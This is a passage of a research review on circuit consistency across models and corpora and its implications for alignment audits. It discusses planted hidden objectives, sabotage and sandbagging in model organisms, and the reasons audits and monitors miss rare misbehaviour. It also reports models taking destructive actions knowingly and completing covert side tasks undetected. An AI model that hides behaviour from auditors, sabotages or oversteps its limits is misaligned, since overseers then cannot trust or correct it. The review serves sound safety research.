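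Even the way software breaks ties can change how similar two circuits appear. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared circuits from two models that predict the next step of a logical proof, an ordinary model and one with 75% of its weights held at zero. For each circuit, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections. The overlap between the two models' lists was 0.666, or eight heads in common. But many heads had equal scores, and the software had ranked those by their position in the model. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about one shared head in every two comparisons. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected by chance.

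Their removal test is more informative than any of these overlaps. Some proofs combined several rules, and the circuits for these proofs contained components missing from the circuits for the individual rules. Removing those components from the sparse model lowered accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher, so the test shows one half of a double dissociation.

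In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) avoids having to decide which edges belong to a circuit. Every edge e gets a score,

c(e) = average of [loss without e − loss of the full model]

and two circuits count as similar if they rank the edges in a similar order. Sun applied this to 64 kinds of addition problem in Gemma 2 2B, defined by how many digits each of the two numbers had. If circuits needed a rank correlation of only 0.4 to count as equivalent, all 64 kinds formed one family. At 0.6 there were about five families, and as the threshold approached 1, every kind of problem became its own family.

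There is therefore no single answer to how many addition circuits the model has. The five families do reflect real differences, since a map of the circuits that used no threshold showed the same groups. The model's accuracy also differed between them, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points depending on whether the longer number came first or second. But similar rankings can't show that a circuit from one family would work on another family's problems. Showing that requires a transfer test like the ones Rai and colleagues and Makou and colleagues used.

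### Many models, one corpus

Comparing separately trained models is harder because a component in one model, such as the third head in layer five, has no natural counterpart in another. Researchers therefore compare the roles that heads play.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models. One task was to work out who received something. For that task, models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters used much the same algorithm. Some attention heads detect which name is repeated in the prompt, others steer attention away from that name, and a final group copies the remaining name or suppresses the repeated one.

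The algorithm was more stable than the heads that carried it out. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at about 30 billion, while other heads took over. Tigges and colleagues measured whether the model still followed the algorithm and found no interruption when the heads changed.

Tigges and colleagues found that name-copying heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in Pythia models of different sizes. One explanation they offer is that models learn the most frequently needed tasks first, and all Pythia models train on the same dataset, so each task is equally common for every model. If so, the timing depends partly on the corpus, and a different corpus could change it. Because they studied only Pythia models, their results support consistency across model size and training time but not across training data.

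### The convergence hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much broader claim that networks trained on different data, even images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models using captioned pictures. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbours in the image model and its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model, and calculated the proportion in common. Language models that were better at predicting text had more neighbours in common with image models.

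They give several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also derive a common endpoint for certain models that learn which observations occur together. If f(a) is the model's vector for observation a, then at the optimum

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

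where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If every event corresponded to exactly one picture and one sentence, pictures and sentences would have the same co-occurrence probabilities, so both kinds of model would learn the same geometry.

According to this argument, the geometry depends on the data, as in the explanation for why embeddings arrange the months in a circle. If the same things occur together at different rates in two corpora, models trained on them should learn different representations. Huh and colleagues accept that models with access to different information can't fully converge, and they found that language models agreed more with vision models when captions were more detailed. They also note that agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1, and leave open whether that is strong.

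Part of the apparent convergence may come from model size. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) examine centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that compares the similarities among all examples. Two unrelated representations score above zero on CKA, by an amount that grows roughly as d/n for d dimensions and n examples, so wider models look more alike. Many studies also report only the best match among all pairs of layers. This gives deeper models more chances of a high score, since two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

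Gröger and colleagues estimated these effects by shuffling which examples were paired and recalculating the scores. After they corrected for chance, the trend towards convergence in CKA largely disappeared. Agreement about which examples were nearest neighbours remained, but agreement about the distances between them did not. The neighbour measure is less affected because its chance level, k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, doesn't depend on width.

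Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend, so it is still unclear whether models converge globally. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the global and local measures compare different things, which makes the contrast between them harder to interpret.

Other critics question how to interpret a high similarity score. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Models can clearly score high without having learned anything, though the problems with uncorrected CKA make the size of this difference hard to interpret. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that apparent alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations, and that a stronger hypothesis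 would consider how models use their representations in tasks. Circuit studies examine this use more directly than similarity comparisons can.

### Models trained on different text

Very few studies rerun the same circuit analysis on language models trained on different corpora. *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) does this for GPT-2 Small, trained on English, and a Chinese model of the same architecture and size. Each model had to work out who received something, in its own language. The two circuits were largely the same and followed much the same steps as the Pythia circuits.

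GPT-2 had negative name movers, heads that lowered the probability of names, which Zhang and colleagues did not find in the Chinese model. The Chinese model instead had a copy suppression head, which lowered the probability of the repeated name. This difference may not come from the language, because Tigges and colleagues found copy suppression heads in Pythia models doing the English task. With only one model per language, it could also come from the random starting weights. The Chinese model was also worse at the task. Its top prediction was the correct name 57.5% of the time, compared with 97.5% for GPT-2.

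The two models had similar circuits even though they shared almost no vocabulary. But the task has nearly the same structure in both languages, which makes similar circuits more likely. A model may need extra parts where the grammar differs. In the multilingual model Qwen2-0.5B, Zhang and colleagues found an attention head for past-tense forms that was often active in English but not in Chinese, where verbs don't change form for tense.

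The data a model trains on first can also determine which mechanism it uses for the same final task, at least in an artificial setting. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), GPT-2 and Pythia models were trained to work out the result of a series of rearrangements of three objects. They learned one of two mechanisms. In the first, they learned the final arrangement and its parity (whether reaching it takes an odd or even number of swaps) at the same time. In the second, they built on parity to find the arrangement. Models first trained to predict the next symbol in documents made up of these rearrangements always learned the first mechanism. Training on parity first led models to the second, and it consistently switched pretrained Pythia models to that mechanism too.

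Other comparisons are less direct. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) trained a very small GPT-2 on web pages, film subtitles and news. The choice of text affected how grammar learning progressed, but less as training continued. The paper compared the models' behaviour, which could become more alike even if their circuits did not. *What, Where, and How* (2026) studied code models and found that the ranking of programming languages by how much structure they shared was consistent across models, but the amount was not. Direct evidence that circuits persist when the pretraining corpus changes therefore comes mainly from Zhang and colleagues' pair of small models on one task.

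## What this means for auditing models trained on mixed web data

An alignment audit is a search for hidden or unintended behaviour in an AI system. Auditors with black-box access can only send the model prompts and read its answers. Auditors with white-box access can also examine its weights and activations. They might train a probe for deception, look for SAE latents that are active when the model breaks a rule, or remove part of the network and see what changes.

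An auditor needs different evidence to report that something is present in a model than to report that it is absent. To report that deleting a certain direction stops a model from refusing, an auditor needs one good demonstration on inputs the auditor can specify. To report that a model has no mechanism for sabotage, an auditor has to rely on a search, and users will later give the model inputs that the search didn't cover. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 carefully reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company "did not find any instances of sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance), without claiming that the model never does it.

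The evidence on data composition gives a reason to read null results narrowly. The argument has three premises:

- Whether a network handles two functions separately depends partly on how those functions occurred in its training data.
- Web corpora combine many data regimes, and concepts differ greatly between them in how often they occur and what they occur with.
- Auditors often don't know the mixture, and they build their tools on other data.

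If all three are true, auditors can rely on a finding about a model's internals only for the kinds of text they tested, and a null result rules out less than it seems to. A part that looks like a refusal module in chats might do something else in code, and a mechanism that operates only in rare contexts might never be active in any text the auditors examine.

### Whether large models converge

Most of the evidence that separability depends on training data comes from small networks, such as the what-where networks that mixed object and position once a few corner combinations were missing from their training data. The largest language models that researchers have pretrained on altered mixtures have about seven billion parameters. If larger models converge on the same representations whatever data they learn from, as the Platonic representation hypothesis suggests, auditors could ignore the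 mixture.

But even complete convergence would not make two functions separable. Two models could represent toxicity and slang identically, with the same overlap, so that removing one would damage the other in both models. Convergence also requires the corpora to have matching co-occurrence rates. This is plausible for months or common names, since every large corpus contains many examples of them. It is less plausible for the material that worries an auditor, such as discussions of how to disable a monitoring system, which might be rare in one corpus and missing from another. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for example, lacked knowledge of dangerous biology. The assumption that representations depend on the training data is therefore weaker for common concepts in large models than for rare ones.

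### What a web corpus contains

Most web corpora come without a summary of their contents. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) summarized 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They defined 24 topics, such as health and software development, and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. Large language models labelled a sample of pages, and small classifiers trained on those labels sorted the rest. The pages came from about 14.7 million sites, but only 18,500 of them supplied more than 1,000 documents each.

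Developers change this mixture when they filter it, sometimes without intending to. FineWeb-Edu, for example, keeps pages that a classifier rates as educational, which also shifts the proportions of topics and formats. Wettig and colleagues found that copying those proportions, without rating any individual page, achieved up to 84% of the filter's improvement on test questions. The best mixture also depends on the goal. For a test of general knowledge, it had much more science and technology, and for a test of common sense, it had more tutorials and more pages about homes, hobbies and fashion.

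The mixture can also change during training. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) documents the English text used in three stages of training a compact model for classifying and comparing texts. FineWeb-Edu's share of the tokens fell from 79.0% to 24.6% and then to 5.8%. The share from educational and technical PDFs rose from 4% to 20%, and the share from one collection of mathematical web pages went from 0.4% to 5.6% and then to 5.0%.

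These figures describe sources, topics and formats, so they support the premise about concepts only indirectly. One of Wettig and colleagues' results even counts against it, because topic and format were nearly independent. Their measure was

NMI = 2I(T; F) / (H(T) + H(F))

where I(T; F) is the mutual information between topic and format, and H(T) and H(F) are the uncertainty about each. It is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when each determines the other, and here it was about 0.10. Some pairs, such as software development and documentation, occurred together especially often, but most were close to what chance would predict. A model trained on this corpus therefore meets most subjects in most formats, which should make it easier to represent the two separately.

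However, rare concepts barely affect an average of this kind. If a concept occurs in one passage per million, and only in forum posts, its complete dependence on that setting adds at most about 0.000015 nats of mutual information, while the uncertainty about a page's topic can be as high as 3.2 nats. A corpus can therefore look well mixed even if many rare concepts each occur in only one setting.

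### Tools built on other text

Outside auditors usually know little about the mixture of training data. Anthropic says it trained Mythos 5.1 on public web pages, other datasets and material generated by other models, but doesn't give the proportions. The company's own auditors may know the sources and filters, but a list of sources doesn't show which concepts occurred together.

An auditor's SAE may be trained on different text from the model, and its latents depend on that text. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, Anthropic examined its Mythos Preview model with an SAE trained on a snapshot of the model from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This avoids the mismatch of using a base model's SAE, but the SAE may still miss rare features.

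One could argue that a model's training history doesn't matter if auditors run causal tests on the kind of data it will process in use. If they remove a candidate module while the model handles a representative sample of real conversations, and only the intended function fails, the result holds for conversations of that kind, whatever the pretraining corpus contained.

A removal test helps most when auditors already have a candidate mechanism to remove, because it can't reveal one that nobody has thought of. Auditors also have few real conversations with a new model before its release, so they have to use records from earlier models or write their own prompts. Even a representative sample can be too small to contain rare cases.

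### How much a search can rule out

If a fraction p of passages contains a concept and auditors draw n passages at random, the chance that they miss it entirely is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

A random sample of a million passages has about a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of missing a concept found in one passage per million. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about three million passages. The table gives the chance for smaller samples and more common concepts.

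| Passages examined | Concept in 1 of 100 | Concept in 1 of 10,000 | Concept in 1 of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 2,000 | about 0% | 82% | 99.8% |
| 1,000,000 | about 0% | about 0% | 37% |

The same formula implies that if auditors find no examples in n random passages, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

A model can learn from material this rare. OLMo-7B's 2 trillion training tokens would make 4 billion passages of 500 tokens, so a concept found in one passage per million would appear in about 4,000. Merullo and colleagues' threshold for a good linear map in OLMo-7B was about 1,000 co-occurrences. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, but the model could well have learned something that a million random passages would fail to show.

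The calculation holds only if auditors recognise every example they see. If they recognise only half, the chance of missing a one-in-a-million concept in a million passages rises from 37% to 61%. The sample must also come from the right distribution. A million encyclopaedia passages can't be used to put an upper limit on how often a concept appears in chats.

Auditors who know what behavior to look for can find it with far fewer prompts than random sampling requires. If targeted prompts raise the behavior's rate from one in a million to one in a thousand, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3,000 prompts instead of three million. If it never appears, auditors can conclude that it is rare only for prompts of that kind.

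### Audits with known answers

Researchers measure how often audits succeed by planting a behaviour in a model, called a model organism, and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever the reward models used in training score highly, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the objective. The techniques in this audit included SAEs, and in *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) attribute the discovery to inspecting active features. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%.

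AI agents can repeat an audit far more often than human teams can. One agent in Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. Half learned it from chats that demonstrated it, and half from made-up documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An AI investigator audited each model 16 times with each tool. In each audit, it questioned the model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

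| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion makes the model continue plain text outside the chat format, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling fixes the first words of its answer. These black-box tools worked best when a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for them. The white-box tools helped mainly with the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. For these models, the white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on chats.

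Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little benefit overall but helped in particular cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with an SAE, and 15 with prefilling using generated prompts. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE had a latent for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator did not follow it up.

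White-box tools were no help with a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Most of these tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, probably none of them from an Anthropic researcher. User sampling, which makes the model write the user's messages, worked because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the chat-trained one, when both had the weaker training against confession.

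In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much evidence from inside a model adds to what an auditor can learn by questioning it. They trained 720 copies of a two-billion-parameter model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each input listed ten facts, such as details of a car for sale, and the rule used between one and four of them. An AI auditor saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, then predicted the model's decisions on 90 other inputs.

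When the models had learned to explain their rules truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, tools that use gradients to estimate how much each fact affects the answer raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any tool can add:

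gain in accuracy ≤ √( ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

Suppose an auditor wants to predict a model's decision on a new input, and has already seen some of the model's other decisions and its explanation. A tool can improve the best possible prediction by five points only if its output supplies at least 0.005 nats of information about the decision that the auditor didn't already have.

Both benchmarks used ready-made SAEs trained before anyone planted the behaviours. The SAEs' weak results could therefore partly reflect their training data, and they don't show how well an SAE trained on the altered model would do.

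Anthropic has also tested its own pre-release audit, using only behavioural evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and compared them with two benign versions. An automated agent used about 700 instructions to generate about 2,100 test conversations. A human researcher then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly. The agent's reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs, because clear examples of sabotage got lost among thousands of conversations.

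The saboteurs rarely misbehaved outside Anthropic's work and similar coding tasks. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that such models should be hard to tell from benign ones without data from the relevant distributions. An audit that used only everyday questions might have cleared all three. The models also made no attempt to hide from the auditors, so the result covers the easiest case.

### Planted behaviours and learned ones

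In all these audits, the behaviour came from fine-tuning an already trained model, usually on data chosen to teach that behaviour. A behaviour learned from scattered web pages may leave much fainter traces.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning on the first five tokens of 10,000 web passages. For each token position they calculated

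δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

Adding a multiple of δ to a model's activations made it write text that resembled its fine-tuning data, even though the passages had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. An AI investigator with access to such evidence identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 models. An investigator without this evidence identified it in 39%, despite being able to send ten times as many prompts.

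Minder and colleagues suggest that this happens because all the fine-tuning examples share a subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. When they reset activations along δ to their earlier values, the loss rose on the fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, fell on ordinary web text. Fine-tuning for general chat left few traces or none. Mixing in an equal amount of web text reduced the traces so much that the investigators usually failed.

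Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the training method affects how easily a planted behaviour can be found when the behaviour is equally strong. They used seven methods to give models of about one billion parameters harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. The most realistic method altered part of the data in the model's original post-training, and the resulting quirks were often among the hardest to find. They also trained models to imitate the altered ones. An investigator using activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the altered models and 16.3% of the time in their imitators.

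Unlike Minder and colleagues, Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect on how hard the quirk was to find. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, easier in two and about equally hard in four. They expect quirks from earlier training stages to be even harder to detect, but they altered only one post-training stage and did not test pretraining.

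Narrow fine-tuning can also make a tool look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports that such fine-tuning often damages a model's general abilities. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens, which converts activations from intermediate layers into the words they would produce at the output, revealed the quirk better in models with more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Wang and colleagues also retrained 80 of the Pando models with a method that did less damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so results on Pando may understate how well the tool works.

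*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether gains measured on narrowly fine-tuned models carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Benchmarks built on such models can compare tools under known conditions, but their success rates do not estimate how often an audit would find a problem learned from web text.

### When an audit needs modules

The best tools in AuditBench didn't look inside the model, so auditors may not need a model to be modular. A transcript of a model deleting files is evidence of sabotage whether or not a distinct part of the network produced it. A probe can also give a useful warning even if the property it detects can't be removed separately.

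But black-box methods have limits. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

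Modules matter most for checking claims about removal, such as a developer's claim to have deleted a dangerous ability and left the others intact. Methods such as gradient routing can separate that ability from the others during training, but the developer still has to test the removal on varied text. The sampling limits apply to every audit, including those that don't involve claims about modules.

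### Internal evidence in laboratory reports

Some laboratory reports use internal evidence to interpret behaviour that auditors have already seen. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model is aware that these actions are transgressive while it takes them. Because this is a positive finding about known cases, it doesn't require a search of everything the model might do, but it does depend on what the internal signals mean in those cases. The SAE latents for Mythos Preview had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and these labels are most reliable on text similar to the text used to choose them.

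Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats pervasive and context-dependent misalignment separately. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. For context-dependent misalignment, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The sampling calculation supports this caution, because a few hundred conversations should reveal a problem that affects most of them but could easily miss one that depends on a rare context.

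### What an audit report should record

Readers can judge the scope of an audit only if its authors describe the search as well as the result. Outside reviewers have begun to assess such documents, as in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which compares the transparency and verifiability of system cards from three companies. The evidence on data composition suggests that a report should include at least the following:

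- What the auditors knew about the training mixture, including its sources, their shares at each stage and the filters, and what they did not know.
- The text used to train each probe or SAE, listed separately from the text used to choose, describe and test its outputs.
- The number of cases examined in each data regime, how the auditors selected them, and the highest rate that a null result leaves open.
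- For each claimed module, the effect of removing it on the target function and on other functions, in each regime, compared with removing random parts of similar size.
- How often the same procedure found planted behaviours, how the experimenters planted them, how strongly the models showed them, and whether the training damaged other abilities.
- Whether the auditors had an earlier version of the model for comparison, since Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results with one.
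- Individual examples as well as averages, because the averages in Anthropic's sabotage test concealed two of the three saboteurs.

If auditors read 3,000 randomly chosen coding sessions, would recognise every case of sabotage, and find none, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about one session in 1,000. If they recognised only 80% of the examples planted as a check, the limit becomes about one in 800. The report should give that figure and state that it applies to coding sessions like those sampled, and that the auditors tested no medical or legal conversations. A hospital considering the model would then know that it needs a further audit.
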